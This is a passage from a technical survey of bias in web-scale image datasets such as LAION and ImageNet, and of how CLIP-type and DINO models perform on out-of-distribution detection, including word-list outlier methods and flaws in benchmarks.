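Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with six much larger collections: ImageNet, LAION, YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (12 million captioned web pictures), WIT (Wikipedia pictures) and DataComp, which, like LAION, comes from Common Crawl. They trained a network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each.

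| Datasets to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| YFCC, LAION, ImageNet | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| DataComp, LAION, ImageNet | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| All six | 69.2% | 16.7% |

These scores are for pictures the network hadn't seen in training, so memorisation alone can't explain them. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance, about 33%.

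The lower scores come from the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION. A classifier that always recognised ImageNet but could only guess between the other two would score 66.7%, close to the 68.2% in the table. DataComp and LAION therefore seem hard to tell apart, but this doesn't make either a neutral sample. Their builders started from the same web archive and filtered it with CLIP in similar ways, so the two datasets probably share the same biases.

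People find it difficult to tell which dataset an image came from. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp, while a network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. This suggests that networks use cues that people don't notice, and these may have little to do with what the pictures show.

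### Format or content

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the difference between the collections is image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves traces that depend on the original size. To test this, they gave computer-generated textures that showed no objects to networks trained on YFCC, CC and DataComp. When the textures were originally 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC.

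Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 removed some traces of earlier resizing and cut accuracy at identifying the dataset from about 85% to about 70%. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the detail that resizing removes, and accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. They take this as evidence that resizing traces are enough to identify a dataset. However, the removed detail includes the edges of objects and so retains some information about content, which weakens that evidence.

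To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by their DINOv2 features without telling the algorithm which dataset each picture came from. Three groups matched the three datasets with 47% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. With WIT and LAION added, five groups matched the five datasets with 31% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He's results suggest.

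But grouping images by their features can miss real differences between datasets. Suppose one dataset contains only indoor pictures and another only outdoor ones, but the most obvious division in the features is between pictures with and without people. Two groups would then split the pictures by whether they show people, and would match the datasets no better than chance even though the datasets' contents don't overlap. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten groups and always found a weak match, which makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

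Replacing each picture with a description of it is a better way to remove the resizing traces. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) does this for YFCC, CC and DataComp, and also tries several other ways of discarding information.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects only | 73.2% |
| Map of labelled regions, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
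| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

A written paragraph can't contain resizing traces, so the 66.1% is strong evidence that the datasets differ in content. However, the model that wrote the paragraph might describe small, blurry pictures differently.

These accuracies limit how much the datasets can have in common. Suppose a share s of each dataset came from one common pool, with the same mix of pictures. A classifier could only guess which dataset those pictures came from, so its accuracy couldn't exceed (1 − s) + s/3. Liu and He's 84.7% then implies that s is at most 23%, counting differences in format as well as content. For the written descriptions, s is at most 51%, so even in content, no more than about half of each dataset can come from a common pool.

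This shows that at least most of these datasets don't match the proportions of natural images, since they can't all have the right frequencies. It is much weaker evidence that they fail to cover every kind of natural image. If 90% of one dataset's pictures and 5% of another's show landscapes, a classifier can separate the two quite well even though both contain landscapes.

The collections differ in content largely because of how people built them. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, the kinds of pictures people tend to upload to Flickr. DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds, logos and other graphics, and fewer different objects in each picture than the other two. Its builders selected pictures close to ImageNet's, which would favour single objects, and their CLIP filter may favour pictures that contain text. LAION's builders also used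 a CLIP filter, and LAION and DataComp are hard to tell apart, which suggests that LAION has similar biases.

Differences in format can mislead a detector too, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found when they shrank OpenImages, and a larger collection doesn't remove them.

Combining datasets may help more than enlarging one. Liu and He trained networks to match altered versions of the same picture and measured their loss on all six datasets. Each network did best on the dataset it had trained on. The average loss across the six was 2.02 after training on LAION, 2.03 after ImageNet and 1.87 after an equal mixture of all six with the same total number of pictures. This suggests that each dataset contributes something the others lack, though the study didn't test detection.

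### Rare things

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counts how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, including objects, places and activities, appear in LAION-400M and four other web collections. An image counted towards a concept only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts. Concept frequencies in LAION-400M correlated with those in three of the other collections at 0.63 to 0.76, although their builders had used different sources and filters. Adding another web collection is therefore unlikely to fill LAION's gaps completely.

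Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often the concept appears in the training data, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. They also collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for more capable models.

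Detection may need fewer examples than classification, since a detector doesn't have to name a worm snake or distinguish it from other snakes. In theory, even a very low frequency is enough for the ideal detector if the object never occurs among the familiar images. In practice, the training images also have to include it. If one picture in a million shows a given kind of object, LAION-400M has about 400 examples. A training run that samples 1% of LAION-400M would include about four, and a run with 50,000 outliers would probably include none. LAION's size helps with rare objects only if training uses much of the collection or someone searches it for them.

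Researchers could try to remove familiar things from LAION by searching its captions, but some captions don't match their pictures. In 5.3% of LAION-400M's pairs, or 22 million, the caption and picture had none of the studied concepts in common. The share was 36.5% in a 15-million-picture subset of YFCC, and LAION's is presumably lower because its builders used CLIP to discard poor matches. A caption search would still miss many more familiar things than the 5.3% suggests, because a caption can match the main subject and omit a car in the background.

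### Pictures that rarely reach the web

Udandarao and colleagues could count only concepts that someone had already included in a test. Many things a detector might encounter have no common name, or appear in pictures that nobody posts with a caption. A factory has little reason to publish thousands of photographs of faulty screws, and a hospital usually can't publish its patients' scans. Most of what thermal cameras and warehouse robots record is also unlikely to be published. ImageNet has the same gap, because its builders also depended on pictures that search engines could find.

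Geography causes a similar gap within ordinary photography. Liu and He note that earlier research found geographical bias in several well-known datasets. A collection can have many pictures labelled "kitchen" or "bus" and still show mostly those from a few countries. For a detector of unfamiliar road scenes, missing kitchens probably matter little because any kitchen looks very different from a street, but missing vehicles matter more because an unfamiliar kind of bus can closely resemble a familiar one.

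Audit tools may work poorly on the same kinds of pictures that the datasets lack. Saleknia and Sabokrou measure similarity with DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million web-type pictures, and warn that it may not detect differences between kinds of picture that were rare in its training data. They expect this to be a serious problem for medical scans and satellite images. A low measured difference between two collections therefore means only that a model trained on web pictures represents them similarly.

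### Evidence that LAION covers a great deal

LAION clearly covers a wider range of visual styles than ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used CLIP features to find the closest match in each collection to the pictures in standard tests. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings of ImageNet's classes, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. For ImageNet's own validation photographs, the figures are 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set.

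A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named 69% of the test drawings that had a near-copy in the collection, but only 35% of those with the least similar matches. To find out whether close matches explain CLIP's success, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million pictures that were closer to the test drawings than anything in ImageNet was. They then trained a new model on the remaining 190 million or so, which included ImageNet. Near-copies evidently weren't the main reason for CLIP's success, since accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%.

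The model did well on drawings after losing the pictures most like them, but a later study by much the same team found that many other drawings had remained in the collection. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the teaching reading than it first appears. In the later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They estimate that a version of LAION without duplicates is 61% photographs, 14% renditions and 25% mixed or unclear. For ImageNet's training set, the figures are 89%, 1% and 10%.

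They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million pictures with different mixtures of styles. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures in the wrong style.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

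Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The earlier result therefore came largely from training on that style, not from the model's ability to generalize from photographs. This counts against the teaching reading for recognition. It doesn't settle the question for detection, because a model that can't classify a drawing of a dog might still distinguish it from a street scene.

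In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for LAION's coverage, arguing that models trained on it have probably seen every realistic kind of corruption. Researchers had long tested models on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. Li and colleagues easily found LAION pictures with similar defects by searching for the defects' names. To make something new, they had to invent six artificial distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one that covers it with stickers, and one that breaks it into bent vertical lines.

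On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, the features of LAION-C's pictures were about 70 from LAION's, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C's. One large model pretrained on LAION recognised 99.8% of the undistorted pictures, which came from 16 broad classes, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. Training it on the same distortions raised the last two figures to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained much of the information needed to recognise them.

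Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory. The best of the 58 models did about as well as the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and a digital "glitch" effect, and much better on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Models can therefore handle some distortions that LAION almost certainly lacks, although they make different mistakes than people do.

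The case that LAION already includes ordinary corruptions is convincing, but finding examples of blur doesn't show how common blur is. Low accuracy on LAION-C isn't clear evidence that its distortions are new to LAION either, since stickers also hide part of the object. More importantly, these results only concern how pictures look, and a collection can include every kind of blur but no pictures of a particular piece of factory equipment.

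Including many kinds of corruption in an outlier set can also be a disadvantage. If blurred and snowy pictures occur only among the outliers, a detector may flag them whatever they show, as one of the road-scene detectors did with some overexposed pictures. To avoid this, the designer would need to include bad weather among the familiar images too.

### What withdrawals and filters remove

Image collections used as outlier sets can be withdrawn or shrink over time. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, and LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, about eight months before releasing the cleaned version. LAION also distributes links and captions rather than pictures, so fewer pictures can be downloaded as web pages disappear. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million pictures for their 2023 study. Two teams that download a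 LAION collection in different years will therefore train on somewhat different outlier sets.

Removing illegal and abusive pictures is necessary, and it takes away nothing useful for training a road-scene detector. Filters for nudity or violence reduce coverage more, because they remove whole kinds of picture. A system that checks uploads to a website might receive those kinds, and its designer couldn't rely on a filtered collection for examples.

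Mayilvahanan and colleagues cut LAION-400M to 199 million pictures by removing copies and very similar images, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. Much of LAION's size advantage over ImageNet therefore comes from images that repeat or closely resemble others in the dataset.

Filtering a dataset to improve recognition can make it less useful for detection. In the same study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the 100 million pictures most similar to six ImageNet-based tests and found that CLIP trained on them did about as well on those tests as CLIP trained on twice as many pictures. They suggest that the discarded pictures acted like noise in training. But pictures unlike anything in the usual tests may be some of the most useful for a detector.

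## Tests of models pretrained on web-scale images

A web-scale image collection can help a detector without serving as its outlier set. The detector can use features from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images to measure how familiar a new image is. This doesn't require labeling any of the web images as unfamiliar, so familiar things among them do no harm. Gaps in the collection still matter, because the model's features are likely to be poor for kinds of image that were rare in its training data.

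### Matching an image to class names

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes the numbers for an image similar to those for its caption. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, use this to build a detector that needs only the names of the familiar classes. Their method, maximum concept matching, works as follows:

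1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a horse" and compute the sentence's features.
2. Compute the features of the new image.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Apply softmax to the similarities and use the largest result as the familiarity score.

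If sᵢ is the similarity to class i, the score is

max exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly softmax exaggerates differences. Suppose the familiar classes are horse, apple and car. A photograph of a horse might have similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24, and a photograph of a sofa 0.23, 0.22 and 0.22. With a temperature of 0.01, the horse scores 0.94 and the sofa 0.58. With a temperature of 1, which Ming and colleagues use in most of their tests, the scores are 0.341 and 0.336. The gap is tiny, but a threshold between the two scores would still separate them.

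The largest similarity on its own is a worse score because its values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily. Ming and colleagues observe that an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every class name, so softmax gives it a low score. They prove that if the similarities are even enough and the temperature is high enough, using softmax mistakes no more unfamiliar images for familiar ones than using the raw similarity does.

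That condition fails for close relatives of a familiar class. A zebra might have similarities of 0.27 to horse, 0.21 to apple and 0.20 to car. At a temperature of 0.01, its score is above 0.99, higher than the real horse's, because "horse" matches it much better than the other names do.

The results show the same weakness. Error rates in this section are the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. With 196 car models as the familiar classes, Ming and colleagues' detector accepted only 0.08% of pictures of plants, scenes and textures. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the same method with half of the car models as familiar and half as unfamiliar. It accepted 84.0% of the images of unfamiliar cars, and 83.6% of the unfamiliar images in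 a test on bird species.

With ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, a larger CLIP model accepted 38.2% of unfamiliar images as familiar. Its AUROC was 91.5%, compared with 90.1% for a strong method trained on ImageNet, even though the CLIP detector was given only the thousand class names and no images from the task.

### Words in place of outlier images

The zebra is easy to reject if the detector also has a list of names for unfamiliar things. The score can then be the familiar names' share of the total:

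Σ exp(s/τ) over familiar names / Σ exp(s/τ) over all names.

If the zebra picture has a similarity of 0.31 to "zebra", the familiar names' share is about 2%, so the detector flags the picture. The list of extra names serves as an outlier set, though it contains no images.

The designer still has to decide which names to include. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, trained a text generator to propose names for each test image. NegLabel, a method from 2024, instead takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's concepts, and keeps those least similar to the familiar class names. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared methods with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set and found that NegLabel accepted 25.4% of unfamiliar images, while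 maximum concept matching accepted 43.9%.

Cao and colleagues ask a language model for the names. For distant novelty, the model sorts the familiar classes into broad groups and lists other things that look like those groups. For closer novelty, it lists look-alikes for each familiar class. For fine distinctions, it lists names such as bird species that aren't among the familiar ones. The detector's score is the highest softmax probability of any familiar name minus a quarter of the highest probability of any proposed name.

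This reduced the error rate on ImageNet-1K from 42.8% to 30.1%, and the average on the fine-grained tests, which include the cars and birds, from 68.7% to 60.5%. Using the true names of the unfamiliar classes would have reduced that average to 40.0%, so even perfect guesses would have left many errors with that CLIP model.

The proposed names don't have to be correct to be useful. In one test, the language model suggested "submarine", and CLIP matched pictures of steam locomotives to that name more closely than to any familiar class. Cao and colleagues also found that names of things that look like the familiar classes work better than names chosen without considering appearance. This resembles the teaching reading of the stand-in claim, since a list can be useful without containing the unfamiliar things that appear later. However, CLIP had almost certainly learned about locomotives already,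 so they were missing only from the list.

The designer also has to choose which of the three questions to ask the language model, which requires some idea of what unfamiliar things to expect. Cao and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because the question for distant novelty still beat maximum concept matching in most cases when they used it for every kind of novelty. They are more concerned about familiar classes that the language model can't interpret, such as highly specialised or entirely new ones.

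Han and colleagues use images to choose words. They take one labelled image per familiar class, crop it at random 256 times, and keep the 32 crops that least match the class name. They then search WordNet for words that fit these crops but not the familiar classes. During use, the detector adds four more words for each image it flags as likely to be unfamiliar.

Han and colleagues' detector accepted 18.4% of unfamiliar images, compared with NegLabel's 25.4%. Both methods draw on WordNet, so the improvement came from choosing better words rather than from a larger vocabulary. The largest gain was on textures, where the error rate fell from 43.6% to 27.3%. But the detector adapts to the unfamiliar images in each test, and Han and colleagues set the range of scores that triggers new words separately for each test set. A designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect couldn't tune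 that range, so the method would probably gain less in practice.

### Whether words cover more than pictures

A list of words has some clear advantages as a description of the visual world. WordNet has 79,403 entries for nouns and adjectives, while the full ImageNet collection illustrates 21,841 concepts. A word also has no resolution, framing or compression, which can reveal the source of an outlier photograph. But a list can't include things without a common name, and a word is useful only if the model has learned from web pictures what the thing looks like. The list therefore can't fill gaps in LAION or similar collections.

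*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of different lists. Its test images come from ImageNet-1K's validation set. An earlier project rechecked all 50,000 images in that set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators then examined each of those 2,597 using a multimodal language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. They found that 655 showed something outside all the classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

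These pictures are hard because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes. They also went through the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences between datasets. The next table gives average error rates for eight CLIP-type models, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set. ImageNet-O contains pictures from other ImageNet classes that an older classifier confidently mistook for familiar ones.

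| Extra names | Plants | Textures | ImageNet-O | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum concept matching) | 41.8% | 55.3% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| 5,000 from WordNet | 1.2% | 66.4% | 57.6% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 relatives of familiar classes | 40.4% | 72.4% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| Both lists | 5.2% | 67.9% | 47.6% | 58.8% |
| True names of the unfamiliar classes | not given | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.8% |

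WordNet's names almost solve the plant test but help little on Fi-ImageNet-1k, because NegLabel is designed to keep words that are far from the familiar classes. GPT-5.4 proposed the relatives, 20 for each class. They help most on Fi-ImageNet-1k and hardly at all on plants, probably because ImageNet-1K gave GPT-5.4 few plant classes from which to propose other plants. Neither list is a good stand-in for everything. Combining them gave the lowest error rate on eight of 13 other test sets, including ImageNet-O, but the average error rate over all 13 was 46.8%, barely better than the 47.2% for WordNet's names alone.

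On textures, every practical list of extra names did worse than no list. An extra name can also match familiar images, which lowers their scores. The designer then has to lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of familiar images, so the detector accepts more unfamiliar ones. Adding names can therefore make a detector worse. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, using 20,000 WordNet names instead of 5,000 in the combined list raised the error rate from 58.8% to 62.8%. Familiar photographs in an image outlier set cause a similar problem.

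Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and that the main limit is the missing names. This conclusion is partly convincing, since using the true names cut errors on Fi-ImageNet-1k by 45 points. But the list of true names has only 522 entries, so it also contains far fewer irrelevant names than the list of 19,600. Adding the true names to the longer list would show how much of the improvement comes from having the right names. The test's design also favours the use of names, because the annotators set aside 980 pictures when they couldn't agree on a label.

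*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when the right class name is available, its features generally differ from those that would best represent pictures of that class, and that rewording the sentence containing the name can't remove the difference. The paper's method learns a better visual representation of each class from the unlabelled images that arrive during use. So a detector may be able to use words to find roughly the right region of the feature space, but it still needs pictures to place the boundary.

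None of these studies compares a word list with ImageNet or LAION as the outlier set for the same model. The closest comparison is with CLIPN, which uses many captioned pictures to teach an additional text encoder the meaning of "no". In Cao and colleagues' tests with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, CLIPN accepted 30.4% of unfamiliar images, about the same as the 30.1% for names from a language model. CLIPN did better on the fine-grained tests, accepting 56.1% versus 60.5%. But CLIPN doesn't use the pictures as ordinary outliers, so these results don't show whether words or pictures cover more.

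### How good the features are

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) compared 25 pretrained models in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Among the CLIP models, those that classified familiar images more accurately also detected unfamiliar ones better, with accuracy explaining over 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four tests.

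Adaloglou and colleagues compared two ways of adapting the same large CLIP model to ImageNet-1K. On five ImageNet-based tests, training a single linear layer on top of its fixed features gave an average AUROC of 93.4%, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 86.1%. This 7.3-point gain is their best-known result, but it doesn't measure CLIP's advantage over other models.

This suggests that fine-tuning can damage features useful for detection. But the two versions also differed in their scores. The fine-tuned model used the highest softmax probability, while the linear layer used an energy score, which combines the raw scores of all the classes. For an even larger CLIP model with a linear layer, switching from the softmax score to the energy score, with no other change, raised AUROC on ImageNet-O from 88.1% to 92.9%. The choice of score may therefore account for a good part of the 7.3 points.

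Adaloglou and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION pictures against deliberate attack, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. They altered the pixels of each unfamiliar picture until its features resembled those of a randomly chosen familiar picture. One altered picture still looked like a deer to a person but had nearly the same features as a picture of an apple. AUROC fell from 87.6% to 50.3% when the score was similarity to the nearest familiar image, and from 94.2% to 49.5% when the score used class names, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker would need access to the model to make such pictures this way, and unaltered pictures of deer would not have this effect, so the result matters mainly where someone wants to deceive the detector.

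Newer models have better features. The table shows error rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k for the original CLIP models and some of their successors. For the column without extra names, Rozumnyi and colleagues tried seven scores and kept the best.

| Model | No extra names | Names from a language model | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
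| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |

Every column shows clear progress, but the best practical detector still accepts about half of the unfamiliar images. This test is unusually severe. The 655 images make up only 1.3% of the validation set and were included because people misjudged them, so they aren't typical of what a system would encounter.

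Models in the DINO family learn from images without captions. Rozumnyi and colleagues added a linear layer to two of these models, trained it on ImageNet-1K, and chose the best of 21 scores for each model. DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, accepted 68.7% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. DINOv3, a larger model pretrained on nearly 1.7 billion, accepted 64.4%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted 80.2%. Broad pretraining evidently helps, but twelve times as many images and a much larger network lowered the rate by only about four points. With 655 test images, each of these rates could be off by nearly that much.

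EVA-02, whose final training used the full ImageNet collection and then ImageNet-1K, did about as well as DINOv3, at 65.0%. Its average error rate on 14 other test sets was 21.2%. Most of those sets are easier, and they also come from outside ImageNet-1K, so the detector may be able to use differences in image source.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a much larger advantage for DINOv2. They used its features without further training and scored each image by its distance from the nearest familiar ones. On four common test sets, DINOv2 accepted 29.3% of unfamiliar images as familiar, while a SigLIP model accepted 54.2%. They suggest that captions omit most of a picture's visual detail, so training a model to match captions does little to make it retain that detail, whereas DINOv2 is trained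 to fill in hidden parts of images.

Two harder sets are ImageNet-O and NINCO, the second of which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked picture by picture for familiar objects. On these sets, Zhao and colleagues report an error rate of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP. Rozumnyi and colleagues got about 30% on each set, even with a larger DINOv2 model and the best of 21 scores, including one based on nearest neighbours. The 8.9% is hard to reconcile with that result, and it seems safer to rely on the 30% until someone explains the difference.

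Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of the four common test sets. This agrees with the CLIP results and with what Wang and colleagues found when they trained CLIP against outliers. Web-scale pretraining may therefore be most useful when designers change the pretrained model as little as possible.

That advice has limits when the familiar images are unlike most web pictures. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP with class names is strongest on distant novelty and very poor on near novelty in an unfamiliar domain. On textures, a small ResNet-18 trained on the familiar images did much better, so a few thousand pictures from the right domain can evidently be more useful than hundreds of millions from the web.

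Direct tests of multimodal language models as detectors are harder to find. *OODBench* (2026) measures how their answers change on out-of-distribution images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% on ordinary images to 74.9% on one out-of-distribution set and 58.9% on a harder one. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder set from 57.0% to 68.9%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary images to 70.8%. These scores don't measure detection, because a model can answer wrongly and still notice that an image is unusual. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

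### Whether the unfamiliar images are new to the model

Researchers call detection with CLIP and class names "zero-shot", meaning only that the detector doesn't train on the task's familiar images. Ming and colleagues define unfamiliar images by the task's classes, not by what was in the model's pretraining data. A zebra is unfamiliar if the classes are only horse, apple and car, even though CLIP was probably trained on thousands of zebra images.

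This definition is right for many purposes. A road-scene system needs to flag a deer whether or not another part of it has been trained on web images of deer. Most objects that end up on a road are ordinary things in an unusual place. If broad pretraining lets a detector recognise them and flag them as outside its list of known classes, that is a legitimate solution.

The objection is that such a test measures recall of known concepts and may not predict how the detector responds to something new. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, call this information leakage and warn that it can inflate scores, especially for methods that use negative text. They add that a model's prior knowledge could lead it to mistake an unfamiliar thing for a familiar class. Suppose a new kind of delivery robot appears after pretraining. No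 word list will include it, and CLIP will place it near whatever it most resembles. The detector will probably flag the robot if it most resembles a suitcase, but may accept it if it most resembles a small car.

The large improvement from true names strengthens this objection. The right names reduce SigLIP2's error rate from 51.3% to 6.0%, so the model must already have learned what most of those 522 things look like. The experiment shows that it can recognize them when prompted with their names, but gives little indication of how it would handle an object that has no name.

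The most direct check is to remove the test classes from pretraining and see whether performance falls. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) does this on a small scale, comparing a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained on ImageNet without the classes that would later count as unseen. For the unseen class "desk chair", for example, it removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. It found only a marginal difference between the two networks on Office31, a small set of pictures of office objects.

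This is some evidence that leakage matters less than critics fear. But the task was to sort unseen objects into new categories, not to flag them as unfamiliar, and the network trained without chairs had still learned from many other kinds of furniture and household objects. The result may also not apply to CLIP with a list of names, since that method depends on CLIP having learned specific concepts.

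Other evidence is mixed. Balachandran's retraining experiment with documents suggests that exposure to a class can make it harder to detect, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues' work on renditions shows that CLIP's training data matters a great deal, at least for recognition.

There seems to be no study that removes whole classes from the training data of a CLIP-sized model and then measures detection. Such a study would be expensive, and it is difficult to remove every picture of a zebra when many captions don't mention the animal. The researchers would also have to decide how many related classes to remove, because zebras are much less unfamiliar to a model trained on horses and donkeys than to one trained without any hoofed animals.

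Li and colleagues recommend testing instead on specialised images that are less common on the web, such as satellite pictures or microscope slides of diseased tissue. CLIP's weak results on handwritten digits and some medical scans suggest that its scores on everyday photographs overstate its general ability. But these tests change the whole style of the image as well as the class. A poor score could mean that the detector fails on new concepts, or that CLIP represents all images in that field badly, including the familiar ones.

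## Tests against real-world kinds of novelty

A camera that counts animals in a nature reserve might photograph a species missing from its training images, a familiar species in fog, or only black because mud covers the lens. Someone might also give the system an altered or computer-generated picture. These inputs are unfamiliar in different ways, so ordinary photographs could prepare a detector for some of them and not others. Most published tests cover only new classes, and several of the standard tests have serious flaws.

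### Familiar objects in the test sets

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each dataset that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar images for ImageNet-1K. They found objects from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the pictures from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife and fungi. The figures were 41.6% for the classes that Vaze and colleagues selected as near to ImageNet-1K's and 53.4% for those they selected as distant. Only a set of plants (2.5%) and one drawn from OpenImages (4.9%) were nearly free of such objects.

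Some test classes are familiar classes under another name, such as "hayfield" for "hay". Other test pictures happen to include a familiar object, such as a zebra in the texture class "striped" or the oranges behind a flying fox. A better model can then score worse. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong network confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker network missed the pole, had low confidence and got credit for detecting an unfamiliar image.

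The effect on scores can be large. A detector that accepted 95% of pictures with familiar objects and rejected all others would still accept about 54% of Species. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were pictures that contained familiar objects.

Outlier sets probably contain familiar objects too. One of the test sets has pictures from 1,000 classes chosen at random from the full ImageNet, excluding the ImageNet-1K classes, yet 32.1% of the pictures show familiar objects. Researchers make outlier sets for ImageNet-1K in much the same way, by using labels to remove the familiar classes. Familiar pictures left in these sets may be one reason Outlier Exposure has done poorly when ImageNet-1K is the familiar set.

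A test can also mislead if its pictures come from the same source as the outlier set. For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) chose 2,000 pictures from the full ImageNet that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for familiar classes. They advise testing only models trained on ImageNet-1K, because the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the full collection. If the full ImageNet served as the outlier set, the test pictures could be among the training outliers.

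ImageNet-O has a second bias, because its makers chose the pictures to fool one network, ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it and found that every other model beat ResNet-50. A newer network can therefore do much better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O without being much better in general.

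### New classes

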